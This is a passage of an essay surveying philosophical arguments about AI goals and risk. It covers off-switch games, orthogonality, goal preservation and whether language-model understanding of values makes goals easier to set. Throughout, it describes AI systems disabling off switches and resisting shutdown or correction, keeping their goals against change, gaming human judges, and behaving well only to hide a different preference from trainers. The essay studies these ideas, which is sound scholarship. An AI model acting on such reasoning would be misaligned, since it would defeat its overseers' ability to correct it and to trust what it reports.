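This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human less reliable. In the example, waiting remains the better option as long as the human makes the wrong choice less than 40 percent of the time. If the robot is 90 percent sure that the action is good, it will wait only for a human who errs less than 10 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. However, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful.

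Benavoli and colleagues extend the result to people with limited rationality. They prove that a robot will stay under such people's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. A single best guess, which is what a standard neural network produces, isn't enough. They also criticise the usual way of training language models on human preferences, which makes a person pick the better of two answers even when the answers aren't comparable. That person may choose differently the next time and so look irrational to the machine, which gives it less reason to defer.

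Developers can apply the idea without building a whole system around it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation with a language-model agent as an assistance game, in which the agent doesn't know the user's intent and has to decide whether to ask. In the survey example, when *p* = 0.5, an agent that asks first can expect 85 points, the average of 100 and 70, while one that doesn't ask can expect only 70. When *p* = 0.99, asking adds less than a point, so a small penalty for bothering the user would be enough to stop the agent from asking.

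The proposal requires somebody to specify the range of things that the makers might want, which is a weakness that Yudkowsky's remarks about "do what I mean" suggest. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which errors in that specification remove the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In the survey example, suppose an agent divides its probability between U and another measure that also favours falsifying, and gives V none. Nothing a manager says will move it to V. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic version, in which an AI built to optimise human preferences plans to cover the universe with paper clips and is unsure only which colour people would like.

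Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a related objection "fully updated deference". Once a machine has learned all it can from watching people, it has no more reason to defer to them. This does little harm if it has learned the right thing, but if the right thing was never among its hypotheses, it will stop deferring while still mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. In their game the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

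Russell's design still improves on a fixed objective, where a mistake is permanent. His machine can correct a wrong first guess about what people want, as long as the truth is among the possibilities it considers. The design also shows that understanding what people want can help a great deal, which the reply doesn't deny, once engineers have made the machine's objective refer to it.

### The complaint that the goal is hand-written

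Critics say the genie argument presupposes an obsolete kind of machine, and Bostrom's book gives them good evidence. He asks how a programmer could give an AI the goal of promoting happiness, and points out that computer languages have no term for happiness. The definition would have to "bottom out" in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers, and anyone would expect such a definition to go wrong.

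Loosemore made this complaint in 2014. He thinks the frightening scenarios assume a "Canonical Logical AI", which stores facts and goals as explicit statements and calculates which action best serves the goals. One bad goal statement can ruin such a system. He favours a system in which many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that its motives are spread out and sensitive to context. He counted about seven billion people as working examples of this second kind, and no logical AIs that worked at anything like human level. *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?* similarly objects that Yudkowsky's argument ignores machine learning, where nobody writes out the finished system line by line.

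The complaint is right about the examples. A large language model is much more like Loosemore's alternative than like a list of goal statements, and nobody has to define happiness in terms of memory registers to train one. But the survey example still applies if something in the system ranks its options and the ranking differs from what people want, whether or not anybody wrote U.

Machine learning does remove the guarantee that a system's knowledge of what people want stays separate from its goal. In a hand-written program, the two are stored separately, so nothing the program learns about people can alter the goal. In a neural network, the same weights produce both the system's knowledge and its choices. Training might base the goal on what the network has learned about human wishes, or on something that merely correlated with reward. The genie argument can't settle which, because it assumes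 that knowledge and goal are separate.

### Contraception and trial and error

Defenders of the reply often cite humans as an example, since nobody wrote down a goal for evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares point to junk food, and Holden Karnofsky points to birth control in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on Cold Takes. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced successfully, but humans aim at things like power, status and pleasure. A biologist can understand exactly what natural selection favoured and still feel no reluctance to use contraception.

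The biologist is a real example of an intelligent agent that understands the standard by which natural selection shaped it but doesn't adopt that standard. The analogy succeeds to that extent, but it is much less reliable as a forecast about AI. Karnofsky himself says only that one could "sort of" think of natural selection as an AI developer.

For one thing, evolution had no intentions, so the biologist isn't ignoring anyone's wishes, whereas the objection concerns a machine that knows what actual people want. Human desires also took shape long before anyone had the concept of reproductive fitness, so selection could not turn that concept into a motive. If a network already represents what people want, its trainers can try to turn that representation into a motive. Developers can also look at what a system does, object and retrain it, while natural selection could not anticipate contraception.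 Finally, most people still want children, so the mismatch is real but partial.

Karnofsky gives a better argument about how training can go wrong even when developers watch closely. If people reward an AI for answers they judge to be honest and accurate, they will sometimes judge wrongly. An AI that follows the rule "answer honestly" loses reward on those questions, so the rule "give the answer the judge will believe" earns at least as much reward on every question and more wherever the judge is wrong. Following the second rule requires a good understanding of the judge. On this account, a smarter system is therefore better able to exploit the gap between what people reward and what they want, which is the same gap that makes reward hacking possible. Adding a panel of auditors reduces errors, but the AI is then rewarded for giving answers the panel believes.

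Unlike the genie story, this argument gives a reason to expect trained systems to disobey. But Karnofsky assumes that developers take no specific measures against the problem, and that training finds whatever rule scores best, however complicated. If judges are rarely wrong and honesty is simpler to learn, training might produce honesty instead. Karnofsky doubts that honesty is simpler, because telling the truth is a fuzzy idea when a question is open-ended, but that should be tested rather than deduced.

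Danaher quotes another of Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky says that getting a goal system 90 percent right doesn't secure 90 percent of the value, just as dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90 percent the right person. The survey example suggests that this is too strong. If the agent's objective gave falsifying a score of 60 instead of 0, the score would be badly wrong, but the agent would still improve the service. An error does damage only when it makes the wrong action score highest. A very capable agent has many more actions to choose from and is more likely to find one that the error favours, so nearly correct objectives become more dangerous as capability grows. But how dangerous they become depends on the kind of error, which the telephone comparison leaves out.

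The objection's third premise was that a system that knew what its makers meant would do it. If this means that intelligence guarantees such behaviour, it is false, because the agent in the example knows V and still falsifies the survey. Pinker and Mitchell can still say that training systems on human language and judgements will usually produce ones that do what people mean. We can't learn from the example how often training produces an agent like the one it describes, because somebody chose its scores to make the point.

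## Whether a highly intelligent system would correct its own goals

The agent in the survey example keeps falsifying because learning what its makers want doesn't change how it scores its options. Some critics think a highly intelligent system would instead examine its own goal as critically as everything else, find the goal foolish or wrong, and replace it. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis fails for the systems that could take over, because their intelligence would govern their goals as well as how they pursue them. Four arguments for this view rely on quite different ideas of intelligence.

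### Loosemore and the machine that never doubts its plan

Loosemore discusses an AI whose goal is to make people happy and which decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. He imagines its programmers reminding it that its reasoning can go wrong, and telling it that a plan so contrary to their intentions is a perfect example. Loosemore says the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care". He traces that answer to a hidden assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, once a system has reached a conclusion, nothing in the wider context can make it suspect that its reasoning was wrong.

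His argument has three premises.

1. A superintelligent system would know that its own reasoning is fallible.
2. The feared system treats its conclusion about what its goal requires as beyond doubt.
3. No coherent intelligent system could do both.

He concludes that the feared system is impossible, or at least that it would notice the contradiction and correct itself. The first premise is very plausible. Such a system would know that many of its abstract concepts are imprecise, that new information can overturn its beliefs, that its probability estimates contain errors, and that limited computing power forces it to cut some searches short.

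Loosemore thinks people miss the contradiction because they are imagining the logic-based design he criticises. If such a system infers the dopamine drip from "maximise human happiness", it adopts the drip much as a mathematician accepts a theorem.

Loosemore prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which many weak constraints jointly determine the outcome and any one can be outweighed by the others. The concept of happiness might be linked to high dopamine, laughter, friendship, people choosing what happens to them and nobody screaming for help. The dopamine drip fits the first link but violates nearly all the rest, so the system would be unlikely to settle on it. He expects that even a badly built logical system would recognise its flaw and redesign itself along these lines.

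The problem is with the second premise, because the feared system doesn't have to treat any of its beliefs as infallible. It can doubt its physics, its arithmetic and its model of the programmers. When the programmers protest, it can accept that they never wanted the drip and that they made a mistake when they built the system. But that is a mistake by the programmers' standard, and the system would count it as its own only if it were aiming at what they want, which in the story it isn't. The survey agent could likewise be very uncertain about its chances of getting caught and still have no reason to stop maximising U.

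Loosemore's argument works against some versions of the story. If the system's goal is happiness and it has to find out what happiness consists of, then it believes that the drip would make people happy in the relevant sense. The protests are strong evidence against that belief, and ignoring them would be as irrational as he says. But if the goal is a measurement, such as how closely people's brain chemistry matches a sample, the protests have no bearing on the measurement, so the system can believe every word of them and continue.

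His prediction of self-repair has the same limit. A system choosing a new design for itself would judge the options by its current goal. It might well replace a poor reasoning engine with a better one, but it would have no reason to let the new engine pursue a different goal.

Loosemore means his argument to cover any intelligent system. He insists that it assumes nothing about human values and requires only logical consistency. But a consistent system can still have bad goals, and so can one built to his preferred design, swarm relaxation. By his own account humans are swarm relaxation systems, and some humans are cruel even though they are flexible and sensitive to context. Weak constraints make a system's motives less brittle, but what those motives are depends on the content of the constraints.

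Language models, which resemble his alternative, can explain at length why a dopamine drip is not what people mean by happiness. He was right that a machine of this kind wouldn't reason like the one in the story. If such a model acted badly, the likely cause would be bad tendencies it had learned, not a theorem it wouldn't revise.

### Müller and Cannon on two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the risk argument uses one word in two senses. They state the argument with two premises.

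1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. The two premises therefore don't combine into a valid argument.

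The argument could use one sense of "intelligence" throughout, but Müller and Cannon think it fails with either one. Suppose the sense is instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo and similar programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within a single game, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. In a scenario from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a chess computer becomes dangerous when it works out that more electricity, or fewer living opponents, would help it win. To work that out, it has to consider its situation outside the game, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

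If "intelligence" means general intelligence, they argue, the second premise fails. A system that can think about more than chess should also be able to consider whether winning at chess is worth so much. An adult playing against a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. In their view, risk theorists place arbitrary limits on the program's reasoning. Risk theorists readily suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. But they don't suppose that it would ever conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, that stabbing someone hurts them and is best avoided, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

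Häggström (2021), in a reply written within months, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent program could consider every thought on the list, since humans can. But considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" may be false by the program's standard. If its only goal is to win at Go, negative utility means fewer wins, and "everything else being equal" holds the number of wins fixed, so the claim is false. If people instead define negative utility as more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program can agree that killing everyone has negative utility and still not care, because the Ten Commandments don't matter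 to it.

Müller and Cannon list four ways a defender might explain why a superintelligent system keeps a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but never inclined to. It might reflect without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the result. They reject all four because humans do reflect, revise and act. Häggström rejects the first because an inability to reflect contradicts the definition of superintelligence, and the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often such a system would reflect, and argues that it would be reluctant to revise its goals.

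A highly intelligent system would be reluctant to change its goals because it would judge any new goal by its current one. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which goal would lead to more paperclips. Keeping the paperclip goal would nearly always win, and the exceptions are strange. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to smash the maximiser unless it adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if it agreed. The maximiser would then change its goal, because doing so would lead to the most paperclips.

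In Häggström's examples, every thought serves the goal the system has at the time, even the thoughts that lead it to abandon that goal. He concludes that all intelligence is instrumental and that both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense. This also explains the supposedly arbitrary line in the Go program's thinking, since the program considers things beyond the board if they affect its chances of winning and sets aside the rest.

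The charge of equivocation is even weaker against Carlsmith's version of the risk argument. His argument requires a system to have advanced capability at certain tasks, the ability to plan, and strategic awareness, so it doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

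Their appeal to human reflection is harder to dismiss. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that humans' real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is unconvincing, because hunger strikers set aside the drive for food for the sake of a principle. His better answer is that reinforcement learning may set an AI system's goals separately from its reasoning, which may not be true of humans, so orthogonality could hold for machines even if it fails for people.

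### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goal

Häggström assumes in his reply that a rational system protects its goal from change, as Bostrom's list of useful means also implies. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject that assumption. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has at the time. If an agent drops a goal on Monday and ignores it on Tuesday, it isn't neglecting any goal it has on Tuesday. They find no moment at which the agent fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

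A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* answers with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up a necessary means to it.

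The critic seems right about Marian, who cares today about how the wall will look tomorrow. But not every agent has to score the future that way. Another participant in the discussion separates two formulas. Let U₀ be the agent's goal today, Uₜ its goal on day *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world on that day. The agent could rank its plans by either of these sums:

Σ U₀(*s*ₜ)  or  Σ Uₜ(*s*ₜ)

The first applies the agent's current goal to every day, while the second applies to each day the goal the agent will have on that day. Suppose an agent can make 100 items a day for ten days. It can either keep making paperclips or switch to wanting and making cakes after the first day.

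| Plan | Output | Score by today's goal | Score by each day's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 paperclips | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to cakes after day one | 100 paperclips, 900 cakes | 100 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that a cake is worth as much to the cake-maker as a paperclip is to the paperclip-maker. An agent that judges every day by today's goal will resist the switch, but one that judges each day by the goal it has that day won't mind. The second agent would do even better by giving itself a goal so easy that it always gets a perfect score.

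Intelligence alone doesn't determine which calculation a system uses to decide whether to change its goals, so not every intelligent system would have the reluctance Häggström describes. That reluctance may still be common. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to show that even agents with randomly chosen desires have a bias towards preserving them. None of this gives Müller and Cannon much support. Their argument requires a system that gives up a bad goal because it is bad, whereas Southan, Ward and Semler argue only that giving up a goal is not irrational. A system could switch from making paperclips to making cakes without its goals becoming morally better.

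### Whether knowing right from wrong would be enough

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a system that switched for that reason could never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals are possible.

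Immoral goals might be impossible for intelligent agents if three controversial claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out.

The individual claims are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it. Dung argues that internalism is much less reassuring than it looks, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A strict internalist would say that a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but feels no inclination to follow them isn't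 making genuine moral judgements. They would also say that a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips wasn't sincere, which may be the right description but wouldn't prevent the killing.

The true morality might not favour humans anyway. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters. If so, a perfectly moral machine might convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which humanity would keep the Milky Way.

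A language model can write a good essay on why some things matter more than winning at Go, so Müller and Cannon are right that a machine is capable of such thoughts. Häggström never denied this, and the essay is weak evidence of what motivates the model, because it has learned to write essays for every side. But present models don't much resemble Häggström's maximiser either, which has one fixed goal by which it judges every proposed change. A trained network may have many loosely connected tendencies, and if some of them conflict, reflection could strengthen some at the expense of others, as it does in people. Müller and Cannon generalise from humans and Häggström from an idealised maximiser, and real systems may be unlike both.

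### Petersen's system that has to learn its goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a system working out what its goal is will tend to arrive at an ethical one. He presents this four-step argument as devil's advocacy against Bostrom and builds it mostly from claims that Bostrom accepts.

1. Nobody can specify a complex goal completely in advance, so the system has to learn it.
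2. A system learns a final goal by making it cohere with everything else it believes and wants.
3. Coherence will lead it to take account of its makers' goals, and then of other people's.
4. Reasoning about how to reconcile everyone's goals is, more or less, ethical reasoning.

Even the goal "maximise paperclips" leaves a lot unspecified. Petersen asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap in use. He also asks about clips that could never hold paper because all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, has been made into more clips. If something must have a fair chance of being useful to count as a paperclip, a paperclip maximiser is much less dangerous.

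The second step faces what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If a system changes its final goal for a reason, that reason must appeal to a further standard, which was its real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the system has learned nothing. Petersen replies that people often make a vague goal more specific without appealing to another one. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, it is hard to say whether he has acquired a new final goal or found a better way to be happy. Petersen thinks that coherence guides this process, and that it is substantial enough to favour some answers over others but too formal to be a goal itself.

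His argument about other people's goals begins with consistency over time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, but knows that when the day arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Her plan conflicts with what she will want on the day, and a coherent agent has to be able to count on its future selves.

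Software can copy and rewrite itself, so it has no sharp boundary between a future self and a descendant. Petersen suggests that a shared purpose ties the versions together, and that this purpose links a system to its predecessors as well as its successors. The paperclip maximiser aims its successors at its own goals, and it can see that its predecessors, including its human designers, aimed it at theirs. It can work out why they would want more paperclips, so it makes useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, the system will see that her goals are continuous with those of other people, and will have to reconcile them all.

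The argument is weakest where it turns from the future to the past. The maximiser has a reason to care what its successors pursue, because their actions affect how many paperclips there will be. It has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' purposes. People whose parents raised them to run the family shop can fully understand that plan and still become musicians, without the inner conflict Hortense has.

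Coherence also places few limits on what a goal contains. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He also acknowledges that some goals may be simple enough to specify in advance. If programmers defined a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, a system that maximised such objects would leave humanity "in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligent systems will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. Four steps with a 75 percent chance each would give roughly that figure (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), so a reader can find every step plausible and still expect the conclusion to be false.

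The argument would apply to any system, human or not, that has a vague goal and tends to settle it by reflection, and Petersen was right to expect that complex goals would have to be learned. But present systems acquire most of their tendencies through training, which adjusts a network's weights after each prediction or reward. The network doesn't first consider which objective would best fit the history of its makers. It does something closer to Petersen's reasoning later, when it decides how to apply a vague instruction, but by then training has already shaped how it decides.

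Petersen suggested that a reinforcement learning system would find it harder to cheat many reward signals than one, and that balancing them would be a kind of coherence reasoning. That could make reward hacking less common, but the system would still be balancing signals that developers had chosen.

### Mitchell's claim that goals and intelligence develop together

Mitchell bases her argument against Russell on her view that human intelligence is an integrated whole, in which emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense can't easily be separated. If general intelligence in a machine also has to be integrated, the machine couldn't acquire superhuman social skill while keeping an objective that a programmer gave it at the start.

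Mitchell also applies the idea to human weaknesses, and suspects that emotions and "irrational" biases help make people generally intelligent. She quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not". People can't load numbers into their own neurons to add up a grocery bill, and he thought a thinking program might similarly lack access to the circuits it runs on.

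By 2021 her wording was more cautious. She wrote in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that human intelligence "seems to be" integrated and that it is "not at all clear" that its attributes can be separated (quoted in Mind Matters, 2021). This is a reasonable objection to assuming that separation is easy, but it can't support a confident prediction that a machine able to take over would have good values.

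Part of her case comes from research on embodied cognition, which holds that thought depends on having a body. A review of the paper, also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, objects that the concept is vague, since systems trained by reinforcement learning already have perceptions and actions of a sort. The review adds that even if bodies are crucial to human emotions, a system without a body might still develop emotions.

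Dung discusses a more specific version of the integration idea from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, developers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. In a short summary of his paper, Dung adds the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis.

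Dung grants that a more intelligent system would probably be better at moral reasoning, but replies that being good at it is different from caring about the result. The two may go together in humans because people learn facts and norms from the same parents and teachers, and because most people start out with sympathy and a need for company. A link between intelligence and decency in humans is therefore weak evidence that an intelligent system without that upbringing and those traits would be decent too.

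Dung also argues that reinforcement learning separates ability from goals in practice. Developers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare to learn from. Game-playing agents have become very skilled at collecting points in ways that make no sense as play. These agents have narrow abilities, though, and Mitchell's thesis is about general intelligence. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward. If broad ability required particular kinds of reward, that would also limit the goals a capable system could have.

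Language models are a better test because they are much more general. They acquired wide knowledge of science, conversation and social custom without a body or a childhood, which counts against the stronger readings of the integration thesis. Hofstadter's guess about arithmetic was half right, because a language model can't pass the numbers in a question directly to the adding circuits of the chip it runs on, but it can write a short program to add them.

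Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adapts the integration thesis to these models. He argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, because both are present in the text they learn from, and that orthogonality therefore doesn't apply to them. He adds that an intelligence without values would be paralysed, because it would face far more possibilities than it could examine and have no way to tell which were relevant.

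Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent system needs some sense of what matters, but that sense doesn't have to be morally good. A burglar studying a house pays close attention to the windows, the alarm and the dog. Human text also records the values of swindlers and fanatics, and a model that predicts text well has to learn how they think. Heylighen himself concludes that the real challenge is to make sure that language models apply the ethical values they have learned, which implies that learning them is not enough.

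*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) notes that language models have become much more capable than those of three years earlier, but certain faults have persisted from one generation to the next. These include sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. If good judgement came automatically with intelligence, these faults should have disappeared. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a fault can persist while becoming much rarer, and developers may be rewarding flattery by accident. Still, it is some evidence against a very tight link between ability and values.

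### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute because it is only a claim about what is possible. A critic has to show that high intelligence makes a large class of goals impossible, which Dung thinks would require showing that certain problem-solving abilities require certain goals. Loosemore's argument rules out a machine that can't doubt its conclusions, but not one that doubts them freely and still has the wrong goal. Petersen thinks his conclusion is less than 50% likely to be true, and Mitchell says she can't prove hers.

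For the same reason, orthogonality doesn't justify expecting a bad outcome. Nearly every possible string of letters is gibberish, but a model trained on English seldom writes gibberish, because training doesn't pick strings at random. Similarly, even if nearly all possible goals would be terrible for people, it wouldn't follow that training is likely to produce one of them.

Häggström describes a model, which he credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which all possible goals are points in a space and a system's goal may move through that space as the system reflects. Orthogonality suggests that the goal could come to rest almost anywhere. If moral truth compelled every intelligent agent, there would be only one resting place. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, and developers would then have to give the system a starting goal that would move towards a good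 one. The goal might also never settle.

Seen this way, Railton's and Mitchell's arguments are more useful as predictions about the values AI will have than as objections to orthogonality. Dung observes that Railton's view is compatible with the thesis, since it says only that decent values come with intelligence by default. If 99 of every 100 highly capable systems had decent values, orthogonality would still be true, but step 2 of the risk argument would be far less likely to hold for any given system. A world with thousands of such systems would still contain some with bad values. Dung, who defends orthogonality, says that we can't infer from it how hard it is to design advanced AI with morally appropriate goals. That difficulty depends on what developers reward and what networks learn from those rewards.

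## Whether AI that already understands language makes goals easier to set

Bensinger's genie can't use its understanding to repair its goal, because it had the goal before it understood anything. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "happy" and "harm" before its developers shape its behaviour, and while it is still far too weak to take over anything. A sceptic can therefore argue that people can use the machine's existing understanding to set its objective while they can still correct it, without claiming that a clever machine would do what people want of its own accord.

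This version of the objection is much harder to answer than Pinker's or Mitchell's, because it allows for the difference between knowing what people want and being motivated to do it. It holds only if AI understands what people want before it becomes dangerous, which has happened with language models, and if there is a reliable way to turn that understanding into a motive, which is much less certain.

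### Barnett's case from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models like GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few months before, had already solved much of what earlier writers thought difficult. He was answering Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He separated three problems.

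1. The AI has to understand what people value.
2. Developers need something they can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and reports how good it is by human standards.
3. The AI has to be motivated to bring about the outcomes that people would rate highly.

Solving the first problem doesn't solve the second, because an AI that understands human values might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett claims the three men expected the second and third problems to be hard, and that GPT-4 made the second look much easier. Anyone can describe an outcome to the model and ask whether it is good, and the answer is about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett insists he isn't accusing anyone of having thought that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

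Barnett has good evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares once worried about the second problem. In Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish comes true in a way that doesn't save her. The wish didn't mention her life or health, and a complete list of what the wisher cares about would be very long. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail dramatically at tasks like that.

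The institute never proposed writing out every human value by hand, though. Its 2017 research agenda compares the task to recognising cats in pictures, which nobody can program directly but a system can learn from examples. Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values shows that AI has to learn them, but gives little indication of how hard that will be.

He suspects that the institute's researchers expected computers to master language only just before they matched people at everything else, when it would be too late to use that mastery. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT-4's command of language so early. The 2010 exchange shows that Yudkowsky expected AI to master language late, but not that he thought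 language was a large part of the problem of aligning AI.

A year later Barnett admitted that careless wording had led people to misread him, and he restated the point more simply. Around 2015, he said, many people who wrote about AI safety expected a general AI to pursue its assigned goal rigidly and literally, but language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. He stresses that this claim is about what the models do as well as what they understand.

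### The replies from Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and that getting it into the AI's predictions is much easier and not enough. He compares progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, but a lack of good ones isn't what stops people from building it.

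Most of this answers a claim Barnett had explicitly rejected. Another participant described the disagreement better, in a summary Barnett accepted. Yudkowsky thinks many details have to end up in the AI's preferences, and that they are unlikely to get there by chance. Barnett thinks the details no longer have to be spelled out, because a very short piece of code can make a system query a language model about what is good.

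A critic replied that an equally short instruction would be to "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers", and nobody thinks that the telephone made AI safe. A language model does have a real advantage over a stranger on the telephone, who lacks the context and is too slow to consult about every decision, because the model can be part of the system that makes the decisions. But this doesn't explain why the rest of the system would act on the model's answer.

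Bensinger expects motives to be harder to instil than knowledge because, he wrote, reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A flaw in reasoning that causes an AI to make mistakes in biology will probably cause mistakes in economics too, so success at many tasks pushes its beliefs towards the truth. Indifference to human welfare, by contrast, won't make it worse at astrophysics.

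A participant writing as 1a3orn objected that developers decide what gets punished in training, so if half the training examples penalise bad conduct, an AI is penalised as much for wrong preferences as for wrong beliefs. Bensinger responded with the example of an AI whose trainers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it comes to want digits of pi instead, but also comes to believe that maximising diamond will get it more of them, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. It then behaves exactly like an AI that wants diamonds, so training does not correct its preference.

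Both men have a point. Developers can put strong pressure on behaviour, but only when they observe it, and the same behaviour can come from different motives. Bensinger's example shows that this could happen, but not that it is likely, because the network would need a long-term goal and a good grasp of its own situation before training had given it some simpler motive.

Soares thought Barnett was looking at the wrong skill. To show that it can choose a good target, an AI would have to pick out something that stays good when an extremely powerful system pursues it. Knowing what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre doesn't show this. Barnett answered that if ordinary people can pick out such a target, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares denied that ordinary people can, at least directly and in a form that a superintelligence could use as its goal. He allowed that careful people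 might do it indirectly, for example by defining the goal in terms of what people would want if they thought about it for longer. He considered choosing a good target less than a fifth of the whole problem, and thought most of the difficulty was in aiming a powerful system at any chosen target.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Barnett agrees that nobody has solved the problem of motivation. Yudkowsky called language models a "small update in favor" of success because human-readable sentences might be central to a machine's thinking, though he thinks the opacity of neural networks weighs heavily against success. Bensinger conceded that the institute should have been more explicit about the difficulty of getting a trained system to adopt the intended goal. It is partly understandable, then, if readers concluded from the story of the broom that the main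 danger was a badly written instruction.

But the replies give too little weight to the fact that GPT-4 did what its users meant. Yudkowsky's distinction between predictions and preferences would cover a model that only answered questions about human values, but training had also turned some of what GPT-4 knew into behaviour. That is evidence about the third problem, though only for the conditions in which people have observed these models.

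### What Bostrom expected

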